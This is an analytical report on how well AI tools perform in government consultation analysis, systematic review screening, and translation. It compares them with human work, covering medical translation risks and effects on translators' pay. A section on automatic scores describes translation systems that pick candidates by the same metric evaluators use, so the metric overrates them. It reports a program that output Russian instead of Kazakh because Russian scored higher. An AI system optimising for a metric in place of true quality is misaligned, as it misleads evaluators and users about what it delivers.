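The Incubator argues that policy depends more on which themes are most common than on exact counts. In the disability benefits evaluation, Consult's ranking of themes differed from the reviewers' by half a place on average, and only 4 of 140 themes differed by more than two places. The comparison left out themes found in fewer than 5% of answers. Consult's accuracy was practically the same for people with and without a disability.

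The Scottish ranking was less stable. Makinson and colleagues call the effect on it negligible, but in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. In their example question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the review, B led with 329 and A had 250, so an official relying on Consult's original counts would have reported the wrong theme as the most common concern.

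The errors were concentrated in certain themes, though. Theme A accounted for more than half of the removals in that question, and theme B for almost a third of the additions. Officials who review about a hundred answers per question early on should be able to spot such themes, and could then reword their descriptions before the model sorts the rest. If accurate counts matter, people can label a random sample without seeing the model's suggestions and use it to correct the counts, as described for the bus comments.

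Even perfect counts would not measure public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. The transport department's guidance therefore recommends "a dominant view was" over "47% of respondents felt".

### Time and money

For the Water Commission, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. They must have checked only a sample. The median check in the Scottish test took 23 seconds, and at that pace the experts could check about 3,400 answers in 22 hours. Checking one answer from each of 50,000 people would take about 320 hours.

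The material was also easier to analyse than one might expect from the number of responses. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns. Two of these campaigns, with about 4,100 responses, did not follow the Commission's questionnaire, and the Commission considered them separately. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one. The two hours and £240 do not include that reading or the writing of the report.

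The Incubator found the same limit in a smaller consultation on digital inclusion, which had 800 responses. Its software identified the main themes faster, but officials still had to read every response to write the full report. Some of that reading may be unavoidable, since the government's transparency record mentions unresolved legal concerns about whether officials must read and consider all responses. Nesta, a British charity, gathered the views of 144 members of the public, and most were comfortable with the tool because it covers a small part of the process, has human oversight and makes no decisions.

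The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. This is a projection for a typical case, and it depends on how much of the budget manual analysis used to take, which the department says is typically more than half. If report writing and project management cost the same as before, the tool can save 70% only if manual analysis took at least 70% of the budget, and the hours officials spend reviewing themes reduce the saving. The lower end of the range is therefore easier to believe. The department expects to save £1.5 million to £4 million a year across roughly 55 consultations, or about £27,000 to £73,000 each.

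The government's claim that Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, worth £20 million, is much less plausible. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that £20 million in total is now spent on this analysis, so the claim seems to assume that Consult would eliminate all the manual work. The Incubator is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations. It has stopped taking new ones for now and plans a wider release in 2027.

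### Screening studies for a research review

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, following rules the reviewers set in advance. The reviewers search databases with broad terms, screen the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and extract the methods and results. Two people usually screen each record independently, because a missed trial can change the conclusion. Screening is a labelling task with one yes-or-no question and strict written rules, and very few records get a yes.

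In 2025 the developers of otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen studies and extract data from them, reported that it did both better than people. It found 96.7% of the relevant studies, while pairs of human reviewers found 81.7%. Its extracted data were 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for people. It also redid 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous medical reviews, in two days. The developers have since revised their paper.

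Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 200 of them relevant, and both the model and the human pair wrongly keep about 2% of the irrelevant ones.

| | Model | Two human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant records kept | 193 | 163 |
| Relevant records missed | 7 | 37 |
| Irrelevant records kept | 196 | 196 |
| Irrelevant share of all records kept | 50% | 55% |

About half of the records either side keeps are irrelevant, even though both reject 98% of the irrelevant ones, because there are 49 irrelevant records for every relevant one. This does little harm, since someone has to read about 390 papers instead of 10,000 abstracts and will discard the irrelevant ones then, but nobody will look again at the 7 or 37 relevant records that were missed.

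The human pairs in this comparison did surprisingly badly. Gartlehner and colleagues estimated in 2020 that even a single person screening abstracts wrongly excludes only about 13% of relevant studies, or 26 of the 200. A second person should reduce that number. The gap between otto-SR and a good human team is therefore probably smaller than 15 percentage points, though 7 missed records would still be a strong result.

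A cautious team could use the model as the second reviewer and keep every record that either the person or the model selects. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss about one relevant record (200 × 0.13 × 0.033). But badly written abstracts will mislead both, so the true number is probably between one and seven. The team would also have more irrelevant papers to read, up to about 390 if the person also keeps 2% of them.

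Spot checks are a poor way to find what a model has missed. The 7 missed records are spread among about 9,600 rejected ones, so a random sample of 500 would most likely contain none. A better test is to collect studies already known to be relevant, for example from an older review on the same question, and see whether the model keeps them.

### Extracting the results

Extraction errors are easier to find, because a reviewer can compare each value with the paper, but there are many values to compare. With 30 studies and 20 items from each, an accuracy of 93.1% leaves about 41 errors among the 600 items, and 79.7% leaves about 122. Recording the wrong country for a study will rarely matter, but swapping the deaths in the treatment and control groups makes a helpful drug look harmful.

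Other studies are less encouraging than otto-SR's average. In the 2026 test on papers about microbes and cancer, even the larger models left things out. *Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (Yun et al., 2024) found that models of that time handled simple outcomes such as deaths fairly well but did poorly when the result had to be inferred from what the paper reported. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a person should still check every number that enters the final calculation against the paper, and search the paper for any outcome the model reports as missing. Checking the four numbers behind a simple comparison of deaths in each of 30 trials means 120 look-ups, perhaps a day's work.

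## Translation quality against human translators

Anyone who can't read the source text has to rely on tests in which people who know both languages look for errors.

### Scoring a sentence by hand

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard methods for judging translations. With Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), judges mark each error, assign it to a category such as accuracy, fluency, style or terminology, and rate it minor or major. A minor error adds one point and a major error adds five, so a lower total is better. With Error Span Annotation (ESA), which is simpler, judges mark faulty passages as minor or major, then score the text from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect). Rankings use that score, not the number of marks.

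Suppose a medical practice in Germany sends a patient this message:

> Frau Dr. Weber kommt erst am Dienstag um halb drei in die Praxis.

"Halb drei" looks like "half three" but means half past two. Here are two translations:

> A: Dr Weber won't be at the practice until half past three on Tuesday.

> B: Dr Weber comes only on Tuesday at half past two in the practice.

| Translation | Error | Category | Severity | Points |
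|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "half past three" instead of "half past two" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| B | "comes only" is unnatural | Fluency | Minor | 1 |
| B | "in the practice" instead of "to the practice" | Fluency | Minor | 1 |

B sounds foreign but scores better, with 2 points to A's 5 (lower is better). A patient who knows no German would probably prefer A, but following it would make them an hour late.

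### Automatic scores and how systems exploit them

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic scores, called metrics. The simplest metrics measure how much text a translation shares with a human reference. If the reference is "Dr Weber won't be at the practice until half past two on Tuesday", A shares 12 of its 13 words and B shares 10, so a count of shared words scores A higher even though A gives the wrong time. The metric chrF is similar but compares short sequences of characters.

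Newer metrics such as MetricX and xCOMET are language models trained on human ratings to estimate translation quality. Some need no reference translation, so developers can build them into a translation system that produces many candidates and submits the one with the best score. If evaluators then rank systems with the same metric or a related one, it will overrate that system, because choosing the best score favours translations that the metric overrates.

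This happened at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which tests systems every year on new texts. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that choose among candidates this way. In that ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for all but one language pair, but human judges later rated it considerably lower than the best systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

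An entry to the 2026 test shows how much such a choice can lower quality. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models, some of them with several prompts, translate 3,277 documents, and used a program that relied mainly on MetricX to pick one translation of each. Where the program picked GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, human judges scored the result within about two points of the six strongest systems in the test. Where it picked a smaller open model, the result scored 14 to 17 points below them. The texts in the second group were no harder, since Gemini's own entry averaged 82.8 on the first group and 82.5 on the second.

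For 54 of the 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh, an earlier version of the program picked a text in another language, nearly always Russian, because fluent Russian scored better on the metrics than correct Kazakh. Adding a language check solved the problem.

Metrics can still separate strong systems from weak ones. When Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by their chrF scores against a human translation, the order closely matched the human judges' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.82). But when three newer metrics were used to compare two translations of the same passage from the 2025 test, the one people preferred scored higher only 56% to 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Specialist texts also cause problems for metrics. On chemistry texts, *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2026) measured agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 for metrics, compared with 0.96 between people.

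Some developers now use large general models to judge translations instead of older metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol because those metrics no longer match human judgments well. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a judge that compares candidate translations in pairs and is told to ignore their order and length. The 2026 results show that general models can misjudge translations too.

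### Human references from 2022 to 2024

WMT's judges score a human translation in the same way as the machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects these scores from three years of MQM tests.

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1 and 3 of 16 (two references) | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5% |
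| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1 of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6 and 9 of 19 (two references) | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Better models are a more likely reason than worse human translation, because the share of human-translated segments with an error was no higher in 2024 than before. However, the judges, texts and most of the language pairs also changed.

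The error shares are high partly because one minor slip is enough for a segment to count. The 2022 Chinese reference had an error in 86% of its segments and still beat every machine translation. Three sets of annotations cover that reference, which probably raised the count.

Errors in references also affect the metrics that rely on them. Kim and colleagues put errors into references and checked whether the score of an unchanged translation fell. When they replaced names with other names, the score rose in 23% of cases with MetricX and 27% with xCOMET. They conclude that no metric detects wrong names, which overstates the result for MetricX and xCOMET.

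The chrF score rose in 98% of cases, by 43 points out of 100 on average. This is hard to believe, because a reference with the wrong names should share less text with the translation. The altered references may have differed from the originals in some other way.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

The 2025 test was larger, with 60 systems. Human references were in the top group for 6 of 15 language pairs. A top group contains the translations that the judges' scores can't reliably separate from the best one, so in the other nine pairs at least one system did measurably better than the human translator. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system and beat the other models in 14 pairs.

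Human translation from scratch came first in a 2026 ranking of 44 entries across 16 language pairs, which Kanojia and colleagues recalculated from WMT's official release of human judgments. Post-edited translation, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document did.

Spoken texts explain much of that jump. Each video transcript is a document with a single segment, while a software file can have 37, so averaging over documents gives transcripts far more weight. Machines, unlike people, translate them badly. In a direct comparison, post-edited translations scored 83.4 on spoken texts and 79.7 on the rest, while Kanojia and colleagues' own entry scored 63.9 and 77.5.

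Human translation from scratch came first, but it is best regarded as level with the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It averaged 83.7 on 1,363 segments, while Gemini averaged about 82.7 on more than 7,000. Human translations exist for only 6 of the 16 language pairs, and the judges did not score every entry on the same texts. The segments with a human translation may have been slightly easier. Kanojia and colleagues' entry averaged 78.0 on those segments and 75.8 overall, a difference large enough to account for the translators' one-point lead.

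An automatic ranking of the same test gave very different results. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used GPT-4.1 mini to look for errors in about 30 entries. Post-edited human translation had an average rank of 1.3, and human translation from scratch 13.3. They suggest that the model may score polished text higher, or that it may favour translations that stay close to the source wording and score the freer choices of people translating from scratch lower.

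People rated translation from scratch highly, which supports the second explanation. The two rankings cover partly different languages, but that is unlikely to explain the contrast, because the automatic judge put translation from scratch between 8th and 15th even for the pairs that both rankings include (Czech to German, English to Icelandic and English to Estonian).

### Accuracy and fluency

A single score doesn't show what kinds of errors a translation contains. Popov and colleagues therefore had 13 professional translators reassess 497 segments from the 2024 English-to-Russian test. They compared the human reference with the output of the seven best-rated systems, scored accuracy and fluency separately, and rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5.

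The professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translation of a segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's judges, and found about seven times as many errors. The table shows the human reference and three of the systems.

| | WMT judges (higher is better) | Professionals, accuracy and fluency (higher is better) | Professionals, MQM error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 89.1 | 83.9 | 9.4 |
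| Dubformer | 90.5 | 83.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 88.5 | 80.6 | 9.3 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 89.4 | 78.6 | 11.0 |

WMT's judges couldn't reliably tell seven of the eight translations apart in quality. The professionals could tell most of them apart, and found that the best systems may have been more accurate than the human translator but were still less fluent. The systems' weaknesses were more like B's in the example of the medical practice's message, and the translator's were more like A's.

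This study is careful, but it covers only one language pair, uses one human reference, and tests systems that are two years old. Translators may also be stricter about style than ordinary readers, so some of the extra errors could be matters of taste. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system took part, but the professionals ranked it fifth on the combined score.

Choosing good judges mattered more than choosing a method. A third group, Russian speakers with strong English but not necessarily translation experience, used the same ESA method as WMT's judges and found five times as many errors, taking about 2.5 minutes per translation. Judgments made in half a minute are therefore weak evidence that a model equals a human translator.

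### What the claim of parity leaves out

Tom Kocmi, one of WMT's organisers, told the language-industry podcast SlatorPod that the translators in these tests suffer from fatigue and time pressure and were not allowed to edit machine translations (post-editing). The 2025 result therefore compares models with people who work quickly and without machine help. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned new instructions for translators and encouraged post-editing. People did better that year even though the models had improved too, and better working conditions may be one reason.

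For news, speech and social media, the organisers of the 2025 test used a program to estimate how difficult each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest. This selection probably makes models look worse than they would on an ordinary business letter. According to *North Small Translate*, the best systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++, an older and easier collection.

But the organisers also chose subjects that judges could assess without specialist knowledge. The 2025 texts were news, fiction, speech, social media and educational material, with no contracts, patents or medicine leaflets. A model that matches a human translator on an opinion column may still misread an indemnity clause, as might a translator with no legal training.

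In 2025, judges could see the whole document but scored it in segments of about 100 words, so they could miss inconsistencies between segments, such as a report calling the same committee by two different names. The automatic judge from 2026 had a separate step to check for such inconsistencies. That step changed about 10% of the scores but hardly affected the ranking, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the model lost track of names in long texts. It is therefore still unclear how well models keep their terms consistent over a 200-page manual.

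The evidence suggests that for general texts in widely used languages, a leading model now translates about as well as a professional who works fast and alone. It doesn't show that a model matches a specialist who has enough time.

### Small languages, speech, terms and names

The choice of model matters more for languages with little training text. In Kanojia and colleagues' test, the best open system produced text in the wrong language for 116 of the 3,277 documents, and the best commercial one did so for 24. Both figures may include false alarms, because the checking program confused Indonesian with Malay. The errors the metrics missed were mostly in Belarusian, Kazakh and Armenian, where models switched to Russian or Ukrainian. A user who knows none of these languages might not notice the switch, so a language detector is a useful check on the output.

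Scores from different languages aren't comparable, because each language has its own judges and often a different mix of texts. Automatic judges are also less trustworthy here. For Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, GPT-4.1 mini ranked the open model GPT OSS 120B first, ahead of every commercial system and the human translator. GPT OSS 120B's average rank over all languages was 18. GPT-4.1 mini is probably too weak in Ladin to judge the translations reliably, though GPT OSS 120B may be unusually good at the language.

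Speech was the hardest type of text to translate in 2025, probably because most systems worked from an automatic transcript that contained errors. If the transcript has "fifteen" where the speaker said "fifty", even an accurate translation of it will repeat the error. In 2026, judges compared translations with the original video or screenshot where there was one. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on those documents and 88.6 on text-only documents. Correcting the transcript first is therefore likely to help more than switching to another leading model.

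Even leading systems are weak on specialist terms, as Kocmi and colleagues report from a set of specialised tests in 2025. A glossary helps only if it contains the right terms. The main finding of WMT's 2026 terminology test is the title of its organisers' paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*: "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". A company that already has an approved list of product terms has done the hard part and should give the list to the model.

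The 2025 tests also found errors in gender choice and agreement in some language pairs. These arise when the target language requires information that the source doesn't express. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so a model translating "O bir doktor" ("he or she is a doctor") into English has to guess unless the context makes the gender clear. This problem doesn't arise when translating from English into Turkish, so a single gender error rate for both directions would mean little. A user who knows that the doctor is a woman can say so in the prompt.

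Both human and machine translators get names wrong. In the three collections where WMT's judges recorded wrong names separately, these made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of the errors in the human references, and at least 19% of the wrong names were major errors. In the 2026 test, a machine mistranslated unfamiliar names and words in a Czech news item about a historic workshop that made iron files. Its German version turned the surrounding region into a mountain range and the tradition of file-making into a tradition of pilgrims.

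### Literary translation

Fiction was the easiest type of text in the 2025 test, but that is weak evidence about novels in general. The English material was the first two chapters, about 9,900 words, of one amateur story from the website Archive of Our Own. The organisers selected the harder texts for news and speech, but had too little fiction to do the same. For Japanese, they chose two stories, from 1938 and 1942, partly because modern readers find the prose accessible.

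The scoring method is a larger problem. Judges mark errors, so a correct but dull translation loses few points, and one that finds a perfect equivalent for a joke gains little.

languagehat (2025), in *More on AI Translation*, quotes an essay by Victoria Livingstone that retells an example from the translator Daniel Hahn. In a French text he was translating, one character asks another: "T'es fatigué, toi?" The obvious English version is "Are you tired?", and a judge would find no error in it. But the French also shows that the person addressed is male, and the informal "toi" marks a change in the relationship, because the two had previously spoken to each other formally. An English translator has to decide whether the change matters enough to express it some other way, perhaps by having the character use a first name.

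Livingstone adds two examples from her own work as a proofreader. An old version of Google Translate had translated "HIP's asthma program", where HIP was a health insurance plan, into Spanish as "asthma of the hip". ChatGPT got this right. It did less well with a campaign that compared water pollution to rubber duckies. The toy is familiar in the United States, but the literal Spanish phrase sounded bizarre to her Mexican colleague, so they had used the word for "toys" instead. ChatGPT translated the phrase literally. However, she had asked it only to translate, and a prompt that described the campaign and its audience might have produced something better.

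These examples show failures that an error count misses, but not how often models make them. Human translators also miss allusions, and a publisher with a small budget may hire one who has little time to look for them. For light fiction in plain prose, the 2025 result and the general progress of models suggest that a machine translation can be readable and mostly accurate. To judge whether it sustains a narrator's voice over 300 pages, people would need to read the whole book, ideally without knowing whether a person or a machine translated it.

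## Translation in practice: post-editing, unedited use and translators' pay

A machine translation can be worse than a professional's and still be the right choice. An organisation can use it as it is, pay someone to correct it (post-editing), or pay for a translation from scratch. Four questions help to decide:

- How much harm could an error do? A wrong word in a hotel review costs little, but a wrong dose can put a child in hospital.
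- How good are machine drafts for this language pair and subject?
- Who will read the result? Someone who wants the gist of an email can put up with clumsy wording, but customers may judge a company by its brochure.
- What would happen otherwise? If nobody would pay for a translation, the alternative to a mediocre one is none at all.

| Text | Sensible choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email from a Korean supplier | Unedited | The reader can ask about anything odd |
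| 5,000 customer reviews | Unedited | Nobody would pay a translator for them |
| Manual for a power drill, English to German | Post-editing | The draft will be good, but the safety warnings must be right |
| Hospital instructions in Somali | Post-editing or from scratch, by a qualified translator | Drafts are poor and errors dangerous |
| Literary novel | From scratch | A draft restricts the translator's choices |

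Dorst, Nas and Zeven report in *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026) that people who post-edited literary texts changed one in three of the metaphors in the machine's output. The post-editors said the job was more work than translating from scratch, though this was their impression and not a measured time.

Many organisations use unedited machine translation without ever deciding to. At the same conference, Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez reported that charities and local authorities in the West Midlands of England use machine translation widely and informally, mostly out of necessity, and rarely have a policy on it. In a Finnish survey by Ilkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen, about half of the public employees who answered used it at least once a week, sometimes to communicate with the public, though the sample does not represent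 the whole Finnish public sector.

### Merali's experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested how much models help working translators and whether larger models help more. The 300 participants came from the freelance platforms Freelancer and Fiverr, had at least a year of professional experience, and translated from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic.

Participants first translated a short text without any software. They then translated five more, including economics abstracts, a parliamentary question about a bad harvest and a passage of fiction, for 1,800 tasks in all. For these five, each person had either one of 13 models, assigned at random, or no AI. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale. Participants received $10, plus $2 for every text with an average grade of 6 or more.

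With a model, the average time per text fell 31.1%, from 10 minutes to just under 7. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71. That difference could be due to chance, but after adjusting for differences between languages and texts, the gain is slightly larger and statistically significant.

The 31% estimate is imprecise because people working without a model produced only 108 of the 1,500 translations. At five texts each, that is about 22 people. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 48%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation seems to treat one translator's five texts as the work of five different people.

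The comparison between models is more reliable because it uses the other 1,392 translations. Merali ranked the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Translators using a model with ten times more training compute finished 12.3% faster, received grades 0.25 points higher (0.18 standard deviations), and earned 16.1% more per minute.

Merali also split the translators by how long they took on the first text. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half saved 21.1% of their time and the faster half 4.9%. The paper presents this as a gain four times larger for less skilled translators, but a slow translator may just be careful. The percentages also exaggerate the contrast. The savings were about 90 and 21 seconds, and both percentages seem to be shares of the same seven-minute average. Slower translators presumably needed more than seven minutes, so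 they would have saved less than 21% of their own time.

The largest model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and training compute varied by a factor of only a little over 100. Current models should produce better drafts, but the trend may not hold for them, because checking even a good draft takes time. Merali extends the trend much further by assuming that other kinds of work benefit from larger models in the same proportion as translation, and projects that US productivity will rise by at least 6.9% over a decade.

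### Post-editing speed and quality

Merali's participants could use their model however they liked, whereas Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) specifically timed post-editing in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*. They used 20 sets of instructions, averaging 75 words each, that doctors at a children's hospital had written for families. Some professional linguists translated these into six languages from scratch, while others corrected drafts that ChatGPT-4o had produced in December 2024. The linguists recorded their own times.

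| Language | From scratch (minutes) | Post-editing (minutes) | Post-editing time as a share of time from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.0 | 3.5 | 19% |
| Armenian | 13.0 | 11.2 | 86% |
| Bengali | 13.5 | 7.5 | 56% |
| Chinese | 18.8 | 7.4 | 39% |
| Somali | 21.0 | 3.9 | 19% |
| Spanish | 16.5 | 9.0 | 55% |
| All | 16.8 | 7.1 | 42% |

Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the translations without knowing how each was produced. They scored the post-edited versions higher for overall quality than the translations from scratch in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish, and similarly in the other three languages. They preferred the post-edited version in 46.5% of cases and the one from scratch in 28.4%.

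The saving for Armenian could be due to chance. Raters gave the unedited Armenian drafts 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for translations from scratch, so the editor had a lot to correct. The Somali drafts were also poor, but correcting one took under four minutes. Linguists rated the edited Somali texts as less complete and less fluent than those translated from scratch, so the editing may have been too quick. The Spanish drafts were good, yet editing each one took nine minutes. Individual working habits probably explain part of these differences, and a short editing time does not by itself show that a draft was good.

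Post-editors also add errors. Mihalache and Varela Salinas had 20 translation students correct ChatGPT's Spanish version of a German text on inflation, then classified 132 passages. About half contained errors from ChatGPT, a fifth contained errors the students had introduced by changing too much, and the rest were acceptable alternatives. The students tended to trust fluent sentences even where the meaning was slightly wrong. Experienced translators may do better.

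A better draft should leave less to correct. Briva-Iglesias and Ferre Fernández tested machine translation of terminology in a Spanish academic text about rock art. Gemini used exactly the right English term in 69.1% of cases with a basic prompt and 81.4% when the prompt included matching glossary entries, compared with 64.4% for DeepL, a specialised translation program.

Earlier translations can serve as examples in the same way. Moerman, Tezcan and Macken worked with only 358 translated sentences from centres for asylum seekers. Language models translated better when the prompt included the sentences most similar to the one being translated, especially into languages with little training text. A specialised translation program that adapted to the same 358 sentences did better overall, though Gemini Pro beat it in 6 of 14 languages. Neither study measured editing time.

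### Patient instructions without a human check

Hospitals have a reason to skip human translators, since professional translations of discharge instructions usually take several days and by then the patient has gone home. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in that language.

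Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) measured the risk in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, using 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. They used Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, which is built only for translation, because the hospital's informatics leaders feared that a general language model would invent things. Professional translators compared 148 short sections with the English without knowing which version was the machine's. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

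| Language | Machine | Professional translator |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one error, a warning to check that the feeding tube was in the right place before each meal became a warning about a "test tube". In another, a patient could expect "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation. The professionals also made at least one serious error in 59% of their complete Chinese instructions, compared with 88% for the machine.

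The results for general models are better but uneven. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. The review *Beyond translation* gives the study's figures for Russian as about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instruction sets.

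Kong and colleagues' finding that 90% of Chinese sentences were accurate is closer to Martos and colleagues' result than it looks. If each sentence has a 10% chance of an error, a section of five sentences has a 41% chance of containing at least one. Kong and colleagues' result is still more favourable, because not every inaccurate sentence endangers a patient.

Small tests can make a tool look safer than it is. Wu and colleagues found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations of four emergency instructions into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese in September 2024. But they tested only 12 translations, and a tool that made harmful errors in 22% of its translations would still have a one in 20 chance of making none in 12. The results for Spanish are more reassuring. In a pilot study, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Claude Sonnet's translations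 were clinically acceptable, and reviewers flagged only one for further review, because of a regional difference in vocabulary.

Most of these models are at least two years old. A November 2026 paper, *Labadain-MedQA*, suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed. It covers Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste with little text online. Raters gave human translations of 100 medical texts an average of 4.53 for medical accuracy and a model's translations 4.18. For fluency, the averages were 4.33 and 3.86.

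US rules require a qualified person to review a machine translation of a medical document when accuracy is essential or the language is complex. Unedited Spanish instructions may soon be so safe that the rule will seem too strict, but the Somali results support it. A hospital should test each language separately, because how widely a language is spoken is a poor guide to how well it is machine-translated. In Brewster and colleagues' test, the unedited Bengali drafts scored about as well as professional translations, while the Chinese drafts scored lower.

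Brewster, Martos and Wu didn't compare machine translations with the English instructions that most of these patients get now. A rough translation could well be better than those, but it could also be worse, because a parent given a fluent but wrong translation doesn't know to ask for help, as they would with an English sheet they can't read.

### Sending only doubtful passages to a person

A company with millions of words to translate can't have a person check them all, but it can use quality estimation to choose which passages to check. A program estimates how good each translated passage is by comparing it with the source text, without a human reference translation. Passages that score above a threshold are published unedited, and the rest go to a post-editor.

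One system described in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* estimates whether a translation is publishable, meaning it has no major or critical errors.

1. Several language models judge the passage separately.
2. A statistical formula (logistic regression) combines their judgments into a probability that the passage is publishable.
3. The company publishes the passage if the probability is high enough, and otherwise sends it to a person.

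In tests on three subject areas and nine language pairs, the models' combined judgment was nearly always at least as good as the best single model's. A prompt written for publishability let fewer bad passages through than general prompts about quality, but the general prompts did about as well, and sometimes better, on an overall measure.

The choice of threshold depends on how much harm an error could do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages contain a serious error. At a lenient threshold, the program stops 80 of them and 180 good passages. A person then has to read 260 passages, and 20 with serious errors reach the public. At a strict threshold, the program might stop 95 of the bad passages and 450 good ones. Five bad passages get through, but the person has to read 545. A travel site would probably choose the lenient threshold. A drug company might find even five errors too many and have everything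 checked.

To find out how many errors get through, the company needs a person to read a random sample of the passages that skipped review. Otherwise it learns only about the errors the program caught.

Highlighting doubtful words for the post-editor has helped little so far. *QE4PE* (2025) tested four kinds of highlights with 42 professionals and found that their usefulness depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed. Even highlights based on human corrections did only slightly better than automatic ones. In 2026, Van Tellingen and colleagues tested highlights and correction suggestions from language models with professional English-to-Dutch translators. The translators liked the suggestions but worked no faster and no better than in ordinary post-editing.

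Adam Bittlingmayer, who runs the quality estimation company ModelFront, argues in Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing* that work on passages that still need a person is "never going to be super efficient". He has a commercial interest, but his reasoning is sound. Once quality estimation software has removed the easy passages, the post-editor is left with the hard ones, so a rate per word based on average post-editing speed would be too low.

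### Who receives the gain

Translators often charge by the word, so their income from post-editing depends on their speed and rate. A freelancer who charges 12 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour earns $36 an hour. If a client offers 6 cents a word for post-editing, the freelancer has to correct 600 words an hour to earn the same. At 500 words an hour, the client still saves half the fee, but the freelancer's hourly income falls to $30.

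Translators' hourly income stays the same if the rate for post-editing is cut in proportion to the time it saves over translating from scratch. Going by Brewster and colleagues' times, that rate would be 42% of the full rate on average, but 55% for Spanish and 86% for Armenian. A single discount for all languages would overpay some translators and underpay others. Even at a fair rate, a translator needs, on average, more than twice as many words to fill the same working week. If clients don't have that much more to translate, some translators will lose work.

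Merali's participants earned more per minute with better models, but only because the experiment paid a fixed fee and bonuses regardless of how long the work took. In the market, clients can respond to faster work by paying less.

Machine translation was already reducing demand for translators before language models became common. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate came out as an app. Translator employment was lower where people used it more. The result held when they used an instrumental variable, which is meant to isolate differences in use that weren't caused by local demand for translators. Improvements in machine translation also reduced employers' demand for skills in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Comparing places can't show how many translator jobs the country lost in total, because the number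 could have risen everywhere, but more slowly where people used the app more.

Most of the evidence since language models came into use is translators' own reports. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. Many reported that they had lost work, that clients insisted on AI tools, and that they now did more post-editing and less translation from scratch. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of doing so and 52.8% were not.

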